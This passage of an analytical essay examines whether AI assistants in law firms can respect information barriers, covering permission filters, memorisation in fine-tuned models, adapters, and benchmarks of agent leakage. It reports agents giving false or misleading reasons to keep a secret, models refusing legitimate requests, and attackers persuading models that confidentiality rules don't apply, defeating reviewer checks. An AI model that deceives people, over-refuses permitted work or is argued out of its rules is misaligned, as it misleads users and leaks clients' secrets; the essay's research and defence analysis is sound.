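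Office 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items, so that folder looks easy to test, but a firm can't assume that the vendor has tested it. A firm that tested only a labelled email in the inbox would have seen the rule working throughout, because the fault didn't appear to affect other folders.

Software can also fail by leaving the user out of the check. Azure AI Search is a Microsoft service that developers use to build assistants. According to *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, two preview versions from 2025 returned every document in the index if an application supplied its own credentials but not the user's. A developer who forgot one line of code could have built an assistant that worked in a demonstration but had no barriers. Microsoft reversed this in November 2025, and a search without the user's credentials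 now returns no protected documents. If the service can't work out someone's permissions, it returns an error instead of a partial list. Both behaviors are examples of failing closed, which Pereyra recommends for agents.

In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, disclosed that a bug in the server connecting its product to outside AI tools could have exposed one customer's data to users at other customers. It took the server offline while it fixed the bug. The bug could have exposed data even if the ACLs inside each customer's account were correct. A law firm that shares a provider with its clients' rivals therefore depends on the provider to keep customers' data separate, as well as on its own information barriers, and can't easily test that separation.

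### The right reader and the wrong recipient

A permission filter normally checks what the person asking is allowed to see, but often somebody else reads the result. For example, the senior partner is allowed to open Beta's memo, so the software lets the model use it in a draft to Ines, who isn't allowed to see it.

*Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, proposes a stricter rule under which the model may use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may open it. For an email, the people involved are the sender and all the recipients, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone who can read it. If P is the set of people involved and A(d) is the set of people who may open document d, then d may enter the context only if P ⊆ A(d).

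Suppose the partner asks for a note about the target and three documents are relevant:

| Document | Who may open it | Note to Ines | Note to Ines and Alpha's finance director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta's price memo | Partner, Beta team | Excluded | Excluded |
| Alpha's valuation | Partner, Alpha team | Allowed | Excluded |
| Target's published accounts | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed |

For the note to Ines, the rule keeps the $42 out of the context, so the model can't leak it through a recommended bid of $42.10, and the partner doesn't have to spot the leak when proofreading. The same rule covers the Teams channel, where the Channel Agent checks only the permissions of the person who asks.

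The second note shows the drawback of this rule, which excludes Alpha's valuation because Alpha's finance director works for the client and has no account on the firm's system. Yet Alpha paid for the valuation, and the director may have supplied half the numbers. Adding a recipient can only shrink the set of usable documents. If one recipient can open six of ten relevant files and another can open seven, the draft may have to rely on as few as three.

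Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews the draft before it goes out. The assistant may then ask that person's consent to use a document that a recipient can't open. If the agent sends messages without review, it must leave the document out. Consent would solve the finance director's problem with one click, but how well it protects the barrier depends on what the partner sees before clicking. "This draft would use Beta's price memo, which Ines cannot open" is much harder to dismiss than "This draft may contain restricted information." The partner needs to see the specific warning before the model reads the memo, because afterwards the only visible sign of the memo might be a reasonable-looking number in the draft.

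A more basic objection is that passing on facts from restricted files is a large part of many people's jobs. When Beta's lawyer drafts the formal offer, the price comes from documents that the target's board can't open, but the letter's purpose is to tell the board that price. An ACL records who may open a file but not who may know each fact in it, and a sentence that is harmless on its own may come from a highly sensitive document.

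This objection works well against using the rule everywhere, but it is weak when the rule is used only across a barrier. The finance director can't open the valuation because nobody gave clients accounts, whereas Ines can't open Beta's memo because the firm decided that she must not know what it says. An ordinary ACL doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a record of the firm's walls does. A firm could therefore exclude documents automatically when a recipient is on the other side of a wall, and ask for consent the rest of the time.

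The rule also has to cover everything in the context, not just the latest search. If the partner has already compared the two bids in the same conversation, Beta's memo is in the context, which the rule allowed because the partner was then the only reader. To write a note to the Alpha team safely, the software would have to start again without the memo. The same problem arises if the partner adds Ines to an email after the assistant has drafted it. Bhatt and colleagues' principle covers both cases because it applies to all the information used in an interaction. A product that checks recipients only once, before it searches, would miss both.

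The rule also cannot correct a bad ACL. If someone has shared Beta's memo with the whole firm, everyone involved has permission to open it, and the software will use it in a note to Ines without further approval. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ACLs can be wrong and leave it to other tools to detect errors. They apply the same principle to fine-tuned models, where it is harder to satisfy.

### Asking a model to decide

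Since ACLs are often wrong and don't account for individual facts, some developers have tried using a language model to decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests a system of this kind. One model reads a description of the user's role and decides whether to accept the question. If it does, the system searches the documents, drafts an answer, and checks that the retrieved text supports it. The model then decides whether someone in that role may see the answer.

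Real companies rarely publish their restricted documents, so the researchers used the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each type of character can cast only certain spells. They treated 603 spell descriptions as the documents and the character types as job roles. A wizard, for example, may ask about the Fireball spell but not about Cure Wounds. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

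ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time with the best of the four models tested. A plain filter that matched the user's role against tags on each spell, with the same model writing the answers, was right 91% of the time. Lorenzo and colleagues call the results close and present the lower accuracy as a tradeoff for a system that can interpret roles written in ordinary language.

The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 questions it should have blocked, while the plain filter let through about five. Both refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate questions, so most of ARBITER's extra errors were leaks. The gap is therefore wider for a firm that cares mainly about leaks, with a failure rate of about 9% for ARBITER and about 2% for the plain filter.

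In some of the plain filter's failures, the restricted text never reached the model, which explained the spell anyway from what it had learned in training. Dungeons & Dragons rules are all over the internet, but Beta's price memo shouldn't be in any public model's training data. The plain filter would probably do better on a firm's private documents than it did here, as long as the firm hadn't trained the model on them.

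The researchers tested only small open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, because some companies won't send documents to an outside provider. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a firm couldn't infer from a better score on questions about spells how often a model would misjudge a bid strategy, and explaining a model's particular decision to a court would be harder than producing an ACL.

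A model could be useful as a second check behind the ACL, particularly for stray copies. It might detect that a passage in Alpha's folder discusses Beta's board and its maximum price, which a permission filter can't do. To be safe, the model should be able to remove passages that the ACL allows, but never add ones that the ACL forbids. Its mistakes would then withhold some useful documents from Ines, but could not give her any that she wasn't already entitled to open.

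## Can a model trained on restricted documents be kept behind the barrier?

In the Dungeons & Dragons test, a model could explain spells that the filter had withheld, because it had learned them in training. A law firm creates the same problem if it fine-tunes a model on its own files. The retrieval filter may keep Beta's memo out of the context, but the model could still produce the $42 figure from its weights.

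### Why a fact in the weights can't have an ACL

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, adjusting the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise sensitive text, notes that this standard method trains the model to predict every token, including the sensitive ones. If Beta's memo says the board will pay up to $42, training makes the model more likely to complete that sentence with "42".

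Each adjustment changes many weights by a tiny amount, and the next document changes the same weights again. After ten thousand files, no particular weights belong to Beta's memo, so an administrator has nothing to attach an ACL to. The administrator also can't simply delete the memo's contribution. Microsoft tells customers of Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning service, that they must retrain the model if someone whose data went into it makes a valid deletion request under European privacy law.

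### What models give back

Researchers have known for years that models can reproduce their training text, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence. Early studies recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive, from models' outputs alone. Later work found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger and when passages recur more often in the training data. Researchers have also recovered large parts of copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from models with safeguards meant to prevent this.

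A model is more likely to memorize a figure that appears many times than one mentioned once in an email. This is a problem for a deal team, because Beta's price may appear in a dozen drafts of the memo, in the board minutes and in a long email thread.

Some estimates of memorisation may be too high, because a tester's prompt can contain clues to the answer. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore measures memorisation separately for several kinds of prompt, from no prompt to the opening words of a training text. It compares two models, DFM Decoder and Comma. On one measure, DFM Decoder scored lower than Comma with no prompt but slightly higher with a generic one. A firm that tested its model with only one kind of prompt could easily misjudge how much the model might leak.

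Stopping exact copies may not stop the leak either. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tried to suppress copying in Pythia-2.8B, a small research model. At a weak setting, exact copies became rarer, but the share of outputs that closely matched the original's meaning without copying it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. That share is based on a rough similarity score, which can't distinguish a leak from an innocent resemblance. But a paraphrase of the memo would hurt Beta as much as a quotation, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can reveal one during routine work such as drafting an email, without anyone trying to extract it.

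This evidence means a law firm can't assume that its own fine-tuned assistant has a leak rate of zero, but it doesn't establish the actual rate, which would depend on the model, the files and the questions.

### Cleaning the data, filtering the output and adding noise

One remedy is to remove names, other personal details and duplicate passages from the files before training. This makes memorisation less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't memorise what remains. It also works better for details that software can find, such as phone numbers, than for a document like Beta's memo, where removing everything sensitive would leave little to train on.

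An output filter checks the model's answers instead. It can reliably block listed words or figures, but Bhatt and colleagues object that it can't detect whether an answer came from training data the user isn't allowed to see. A recommended bid of $42.10 looks the same whether it came from Beta's memo or from public accounts.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The idea is that the finished model should be almost the same whether or not any one document was in the training set. Let A be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one document. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

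P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so nobody can learn much about the document from the model. When ε is 8, one probability can be about 3,000 times the other, which promises very little. To meet the guarantee, the software typically limits how far any one document can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide the movement. (Language models usually get a slightly looser version, which allows a small probability that the bound fails.)

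Differential privacy is hard to use as an information barrier because it protects one document at a time, and Beta's price is in many. For k related documents, the bound weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, one document can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11, but 50 documents about Beta's bid can change it by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. To limit the combined effect of all 50 to a factor of 1.11, the firm would have to cut ε to 0.002, which takes 50 times as much noise in the simplest methods.

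So much noise would also hide what the firm wanted the model to learn, such as house style, which recurs across many documents just as the price of a large deal does. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting whole groups of documents makes the method impractical for businesses. They don't measure the loss, and a firm with a very large archive could tolerate more noise than one with a few thousand files. But their argument is convincing for a barrier, because the protected group may be everything the firm holds on one client.

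### A separate model for each side

The firm could instead train one model on Beta's files for the Beta team and another on Alpha's files for the Alpha team. Adapters would take less computing to train, because they are small sets of extra weights added to an original model that stays unchanged. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes two such designs. AdapterSwap trains an adapter for each access level, then selects and combines adapters when someone asks a question. PermissionedLLMs do something similar for each set of records that requires the same credentials.

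This gives a much stronger guarantee than a filter. If Beta's files were used to train only Beta's adapter, and ordinary software never loads that adapter for Ines, the model answering her has learned nothing from them. The firm can test that software as it would any permission check on a file.

The main drawback is the number of adapters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the cost of running and maintaining them grows with the number of roles. A law firm with a wall around every matter might need hundreds of adapters, many with too few files to learn much from. Combining adapters also combines the confidential information in them, so if the senior partner's session loads both Alpha's and Beta's, any draft it produces may draw on both.

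### Who may use a model, and what may it learn?

Bhatt and colleagues propose that, in all these designs, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to open every document in its training set. They apply the same principle to retrieval, requiring everyone involved in an interaction to have access to whatever the assistant retrieves.

Suppose the firm has four users and five documents:

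| Document | Partner | Ines | Omar | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Template contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamma's contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alpha's valuation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beta's price memo | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A safe choice is any group of people and any group of documents for which every cell where they meet says "Yes". Mathematicians call this a biclique. It is maximal if the firm can't add another person or document without running into a "No". This table has five maximal bicliques:

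| Who may use the model | What it may learn from | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Style guide, template | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Partner, Ines, Omar | Style guide, template, Gamma's contract | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Partner, Ines | Style guide, template, Gamma's contract, Alpha's valuation | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Partner, Omar | Style guide, template, Gamma's contract, Beta's memo | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Partner | All five | 1 × 5 = 5 |

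Each document the firm adds to the training data can only shrink the group of people who may use the model. The largest product, 9, comes from leaving out both bidders' files and the trainee. Only the partner could use a model trained on both bidders' files, and even the partner would need another model to write to Ines.

Finding the largest biclique is very slow in a big organisation, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. Their software takes each distinct ACL as a candidate group of users, collects every document the whole group may open, and adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. It discards results below a minimum size and picks the one with the largest product. In the example, starting from the ACL on Gamma's contract gives the best answer directly.

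The product gives every document equal weight, although some are more useful than others. A firm that mostly wants its drafts to follow house style might prefer the 4 × 2 model, since the style guide and template would teach the model most of that style and the trainee could use it too. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting important people or documents more heavily as a future extension.

The rule is arguably stricter than the one lawyers apply to themselves. Omar becomes a better drafter by working on Gamma's contracts, and nobody expects him to forget that skill when he works for someone else. He can usually tell a well-drafted clause from a client's secret, and the firm can ask him what he remembers. A model that had learned only phrasing from those contracts would be no worse, but the firm has no dependable way to find out whether it has also kept secrets. A sensible compromise is to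 train on documents that everyone may open and leave confidential facts to retrieval, where a permission filter can work.

### The rule in Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues say that Copilot Tuning uses an initial version of their method. In Microsoft's earlier instructions, the person making a model picks a SharePoint location and the groups that will use the model. The software then analyses the ACLs, which can take up to 24 hours, and removes documents that the chosen groups can't open. It may also suggest more groups. At launch in May 2025, Microsoft described this as an automatic check that the people who can use the model match those who can see the data.

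Keeping a model's permissions matched to those of its training documents is harder. If the firm tuned a model on Gamma's contracts in June and removed Ines's access to the contracts in September, a search index would reflect the change at its next update, but she could still use the model until someone changed its permissions. Microsoft recommends treating each tuned model as a copy of its training data, which is good advice for any fine-tuned model.

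Microsoft's 2026 documentation leaves more to the customer. Its admin guide says the service takes a snapshot of the chosen files and records their ACLs at the time of tuning. DLP and retention policies on the original files don't apply to the snapshot, and the agent's owner can change who may use the agent at any time. The guide doesn't mention rechecking whether those users can open the training files. The overview says that tuned agents return only information users are authorised to access. It no longer says that the software excludes files the chosen groups can't open, so a firm should ask whether those files are still excluded.

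Few law firms could have used Copilot Tuning, because the preview that began in April 2026 was for organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, according to itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning*. itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio* reports that Microsoft then announced it would pause tuning by 20 August to move it to another product. A new preview was planned for September and general release from December. Existing tuned models were to keep working during the pause.

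### One model that behaves differently for each user

Some researchers want a single model to serve everyone and withhold information that a particular user isn't allowed to know. This would remove the need for hundreds of adapters, but the barrier would depend on the model's behaviour.

Almheiri and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer or refuse according to the user's role. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each and trained the models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. When the same model both judged the request and wrote the answer, it granted between 24% and 50% of forbidden requests and refused between 5% and 23% of permitted ones. Models trained only to decide whether to grant access did better, but the best still allowed 18% of forbidden requests.

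The models almost always refused outsiders with made-up roles, but an information barrier has to stop colleagues with real ones. All of the models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers didn't test how to add or change a role after training, which a law firm would have to do whenever it opened a matter.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while the model writes. The researchers first compared that activity with and without a permission rule in the prompt, and found the differences concentrated in a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small correction along such directions for each permission level and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

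Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on questions about medical-system records, with four roles and four permission levels for each. Without any control, two small models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of answers. Rules in the prompt cut this to 9% for one model and 42% for the other, and the better version of PERMIT cut it to 0% and 2.5%. They don't report a refusal rate, but the answers contained about as much of the permitted information as before, or slightly more, so the low leakage didn't come from refusing everything.

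These results are impressive, but the model was reading the restricted text in its context, not recalling it from training. PERMIT might also suppress facts that a model had learned from Beta's files, but this experiment doesn't show that it would. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to ordinary access controls.

### Why a low leak rate is weaker than exclusion

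Suppose a fine-tuned model leaked in 2.5% of its answers to questions that touched on Beta's bid. If leaks were independent, the Alpha team would have just over a 50% chance of seeing one within 28 questions and about a 92% chance within 100. Real answers aren't independent, and many questions would be harmless. But the Alpha team will ask about this target repeatedly, and Beta loses its advantage the first time the price gets out.

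A measured leak rate of zero is better, but it is still an estimate. If 3,000 independent test questions produced no leaks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that ran 10,000 similar queries might leak ten times. The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the test, and nobody can list in advance everything an associate will ask.

Under the *Bolkiah* test, a firm that had trained Alpha's assistant on Beta's memo would struggle to show that no real risk of disclosure remained.

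Exclusion can fail too, for instance if someone saved a copy of the memo in the folder of template contracts. But the firm could search the training files for Beta's price, find the mistake, and show the court the result, whereas it can't search the weights in the same way.

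## Can a model be relied on to judge who may know what?

A firm can prove that an assistant had no access to a document more easily than it can prove that the assistant rarely leaks what it reads, but denying access isn't always possible. Omar works on Beta's bid and needs the price memo to do his job, so his assistant has to be able to read it too. Whether the assistant should then put the $42 figure in an email depends on who will read the email and why, and the memo's ACL doesn't contain that information.

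Permissions also tend to cover whole files. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) give the example of a personnel document with both office addresses and performance reports. Filtering out the document hides the addresses from everyone, but letting it through may show a manager performance reports on another department's staff. They want models that can tell which parts each reader may have, used alongside ordinary access controls.

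### When is a disclosure proper?

The main theory behind this work is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) illustrates this with medical data, which a patient may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to receive. The data are the same either way, so labelling them "sensitive" doesn't determine who may receive them.

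The theory describes a flow by five elements: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it travels (the "transmission principle"). Suppose Omar's assistant drafts four emails that mention Beta's price limit. The subject, the sender and the type of information are the same each time, but the answer changes with the other two:

| Recipient | Terms | Proper? |
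|---|---|---|
| Beta's finance director | In confidence, to arrange funding | Yes |
| The target's bankers | During negotiations | No, it gives away Beta's limit |
| A competition authority | In reply to a lawful demand | Usually |
| Ines, on the Alpha team | Any | No, the barrier forbids it |

The ACL lets the assistant use the memo for all four emails, but Bhatt and colleagues' rule on recipients would exclude it from all four by default.

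Contextual integrity identifies which factors to consider, but someone still has to supply the norms, which differ between professions. According to *ContextAdapt* (2026), finance professionals owe confidentiality to their employer as much as to their client, while in government the duty mainly protects the institution's own information, such as sources and methods. A model that had learned the medical norm could confidently misapply it in a bank.

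Researchers began testing language models against the theory a few years ago. ConfAIde, an early test, found that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). CI-Bench followed with a much larger set of synthetic cases. PrivacyLens then had models act as agents, and found that they could recognise a privacy norm when asked about it but still break it during a task. Later tests have therefore mostly measured what agents do.

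### Following a written rule

The simplest test is to give the model an explicit access rule and check whether it obeys. The model can fail by disclosing information the user isn't allowed to see or by withholding information the user is allowed to see. These errors need separate scores because a model can avoid the first entirely by refusing every request and the second by answering every request.

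Fazlija and colleagues invented a company with 45,233 employees and two rules for access to their data. Employees may see all their own data, and the only others who may see it are their supervisor and the human resources department. Each prompt contained the rules, the record in question and five other records. The researchers tested seven models on three sets of 3,500 questions.

Grok-2 did best overall, correctly handling 96% of authorised requests and 65% of unauthorised ones. GPT-4o handled 84% and 58% correctly. Llama 3.3 handled 98% and 24% correctly, which suggests that it was helpful largely because it did not apply the access rules. GPT-4o was also too cautious with some legitimate requests, and its success rate fell to 59% when supervisors mentioned their position in them.

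Real organisations have many overlapping rules. OrgAccess, another test from 2025, simulates them with invented hierarchies and combinations of permissions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) report in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that even GPT-4.1 struggled on OrgAccess when several rules interacted.

For their own test, Klisura and colleagues took two existing collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and added four roles to each database. The most senior role could read everything, and the most junior only a few harmless tables. The model had to turn each question into a database query if the user's role allowed it, and refuse otherwise. If T is the set of tables a role may read, and C(t) the columns it may read in table t, then a query y is allowed when

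tab(y) ⊆ T, and col(y, t) ⊆ C(t) for every table t in y.

In words, every table and column that the query uses must be on the role's list.

On BIRD, which has longer policies, GPT-4o-mini working alone let through 24% of the requests it should have refused. When the researchers had one step write the query and a second step check it against the policy, that share fell to 5%. The share of refusals that were mistaken also fell, from 35% to 23%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing indiscriminately. But the split design also did worse as policies grew. Its score for refusals, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. A law firm with an information barrier around every matter has a very long policy.

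The models in both studies are old, and some are small, so current ones would probably do better. A more basic reason not to give models this job is that ordinary software can do it when the rule is exact, so a model's judgement is worth its risks only where nobody has managed to write the rule down. Klisura and colleagues used ordinary software to work out which requests each role allowed, so that they could grade the models' answers. The same kind of software can enforce the wall between Ines and Beta's files, which is an equally exact rule.

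### Discretion in office work

Most office rules about who may know what are unwritten. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules in 125 invented workplace scenarios. In each, an employee asks an agent to write to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone elsewhere in the organisation or an outsider. The agent's searches return four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient should not have. A model simulates the company's email, calendar and other tools, and a model also judges which facts ended up in the message.

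The results for five of the nine models were:

| Model | Sensitive facts disclosed | Messages with at least one disclosure | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 28% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 26% | 95% |
| Grok-3 | 27% | 51% | 95% |

Agents that included more of the needed facts tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 looks discreet partly because it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. But the tradeoff isn't fixed, since GPT-4.1 was as informative as Grok-3 and leaked less than half as much.

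Agents leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less when writing to outsiders, so they seem to have some sense of organisational boundaries. They were worse at judging whether a particular fact was appropriate for the recipient. One failure Fu and colleagues mention is revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, which is almost exactly the danger to Beta.

GPT-5 leaked more when the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer, a request lawyers on a deal often make. When the user also listed places to look, the share of messages with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the messages contained fewer of the needed facts.

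Some of these disclosures are debatable. Human reviewers agreed with the labels "needed" and "sensitive" between 82.5% and 95% of the time, depending on the comparison. That is good agreement for a question of social norms, but the remaining disagreement means that a model with perfect judgement might not score zero.

### Do stronger models leak less?

Fu and colleagues found the reverse within the GPT-4.1 family, where larger versions included more of the needed facts but also leaked more. They suggest that the smaller models often overlooked sensitive details in long documents and so left some of them out by accident. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced leaks only slightly.

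Results for models released in the second half of 2026 are mixed. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, shared documents and calendars. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that runs its tools. In one task, a human resources employee asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes the candidate's background check in its message to the hiring manager.

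Claude Opus 5 did best, leaking at least once in 32.5% of tasks, though this rose to 43.6% when it ran in a different framework. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0% of tasks, depending on the framework, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so task completion is a poor guide to whether an agent will leak.

These rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make unnecessary disclosure more likely, though they never asked for protected information outright. They then kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked information. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates themselves.

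Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in a single attempt, and on 46.0% at least once in five attempts. If every task had carried the same independent chance of a leak on each attempt, the five-attempt figure would have been about 86%. The leaks were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and more than half the tasks never produced one. A firm that tests an agent repeatedly on its own kinds of work could find many of the dangerous tasks in advance, but only among the kinds it tests.

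Leak rates also varied widely by type of information, averaging 17.1% across the 12 agents for credit-card information and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents seem to protect information that would look secret in any setting. A price limit in a board memo looks like an ordinary business figure and is dangerous to disclose only because of the situation, so its leak rate may be closer to that of personal preferences, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

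*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's replies reveal a secret without stating it. The researchers gave each model an invented user's records, some of which pointed to a sensitive fact such as a medical condition, and had it answer routine messages about travel or meals. Another model, acting as the recipient, read only the exchange and guessed the secret. The researchers then subtracted its success rate on replies written without the sensitive records, to allow for lucky guesses.

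When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the secret in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. A case counted if any of five replies let the recipient identify the secret within three guesses. For example, a reply might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. A recommended opening bid of $42.10 also leaks a secret without naming it.

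Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result in one of these studies and one of the best in the other. The studies differ in the type of secret, the wording of the tasks and the surrounding software, and any of these could explain the gap. A firm therefore can't apply a leak rate from one published test to its own assistant. More capable models can leak less, but not reliably.

### What does discretion cost?

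In CI-Work, instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the share of its messages with a disclosure from 28% to 21%, but also cut the share of needed facts it included from 93% to 81%. A prompt that had the model consider the sender, the recipient and each fact in turn reduced disclosures about as much while keeping 85% of the needed facts.

More recent results are better. The privacy instruction in InferPriv reduced the three most discreet models' completed work by less than one percentage point. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a similarly small reduction in helpfulness from adding a separate reviewer. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 389 tasks with working email, chat and calendar services. A general privacy instruction lowered the average leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Having GPT-5.4 review each outgoing message and pass it, make it vaguer or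 block it cut the rate to 17.8%, while helpfulness stayed almost the same, at 2.59 out of 3 compared with 2.60.

Wang and Zhang also varied the question the reviewer had to answer. The leak rate was 26.5% when the question was whether a message identified somebody, 19.7% when it was whether each fact was necessary for the task (which is close to need to know), and 17.8% when it was about contextual integrity. The theory therefore helps, but most of the benefit came from having a separate review with a definite question.

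Keeping information confidential can also make a model less honest. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company whose agents assign staff to projects. Two agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague after incidents of harassment, and other agents then pressed the two agents for reasons. Among the openly available models tested, 71% of agents disclosed the reason when they had no instruction on confidentiality. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%.

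So agents can keep a secret well when somebody tells them exactly what not to reveal. But of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although they could have declined to explain. A law firm could not accept that from an agent. If the target's bankers ask why Beta won't raise its offer, Omar may refuse to answer, but professional rules forbid him to invent a reason.

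### A safeguard that the other side can argue with

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to extract the secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* drops that assumption and raises a structural objection. A model decides whether a confidentiality rule applies by reading the conversation, and the person who wants the information has written part of it. That person only has to lead the model to conclude that the rule doesn't apply. This doesn't work on an access control list, because its decisions don't depend on what the user writes.

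The researchers tested a defence consisting of detailed instructions, which an earlier team had refined by automated search against known ways of extracting information. Agents given these instructions leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under the kinds of attempts the designers had anticipated, and 43.8% to 75.6% under new ones. They completed only 44.7% of harmless requests. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and a smaller comparison with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found similarly high leak rates.

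Current models may be harder to mislead, so the higher range is probably not a good estimate for them. The gap between the two ranges is more worrying. A firm that tested this defence only against the attempts it expected would have reported a leak rate of about 3% or less, when the rate under new attempts was more than ten times higher. Better models could lower both rates, but they would still be reading text from the person who wants the secret.

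The objection still partly applies to a separate reviewer if it reads the same material. When the researchers tested a reviewing model that only gave advice, using live email and document accounts, 34.7% of protected items still leaked. They propose FlowSeal, which puts a compulsory check outside the agent's conversation.

How much this matters depends on who is asking. Ines probably isn't trying to steal Beta's price, and for colleagues like her the ordinary leak rates are more relevant. But the target's bankers have a strong reason to want the price, and an agent that handles Beta's correspondence will read their emails. Colleagues may also act in bad faith, as the German banks' carefully split trades suggest.

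### Don't professionals rely on judgement too?

A skilful negotiator may also persuade a tired associate to reveal more than the client would like, and firms still let associates negotiate. It would therefore be unfair to reject a model only because its judgement might fail, when any lawyer's might too. But firms don't rely on an associate's judgement alone, since they can also train the associate, keep them off a matter, and punish a breach.

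A model can be trained to respect confidentiality, much as an associate can. *Loyal Agents* describes how researchers rewarded a model for respecting contextual norms in a small set of invented cases. This substantially reduced improper disclosure without harming the model's other work. A firm can also train a model on ten thousand hypothetical cases before using it for client work, far more than any associate would agree to work through.

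What a model learns from one collection of documents, however, may not carry over to another. Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model that scored 0.93 for refusals on the collection it had trained on and 0.66 on the other one. Professional exceptions are harder still. Under the rules described in *ContextAdapt*, an accountant who suspects that a client is breaking the law must first try to resolve the matter internally, and may generally go to an authority only if that fails, the matter is serious and disclosure is in the public interest. A model would have to know this sequence and recognise which stage it had reached. If it had learned this wrongly, every copy would make the same mistake, whereas a badly trained associate is only one person. *Privacy Conductor* also points out that after any amount of training "the model still makes the decision".

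**Recusal** works better for a model than for a person, because a new session without the memo has nothing to forget, provided the model didn't train on the memo and carries over no notes. *Loyal Agents* describes AirGapAgent, a design that limits an agent to the data its task requires. Somebody, or some other software, must decide what to withhold before the agent reads it, so recusing a model is a form of access control. If the agent had to notice the conflict itself, the firm would again be relying on the agent's judgement, and only after the agent had seen enough to recognise the problem.

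**Sanctions** that deter lawyers have no good counterpart for models. A lawyer knows that leaking a client's secret can end a career. A firm can retrain or withdraw a model that leaks, which may prevent the next leak, but there is little reason to think the prospect deters the model as disbarment deters a lawyer. The penalty has to fall on the people who built, chose or supervised the model. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) suggests that the legal profession could bring actions against companies whose chatbots give legal advice, or set standards for evaluating and certifying the chatbots. The proposal concerns unlicensed advice, not information barriers, but certification could also give vendors a reason to make their models more discreet, though a court could not use it to determine whether a certified model had leaked Beta's price.

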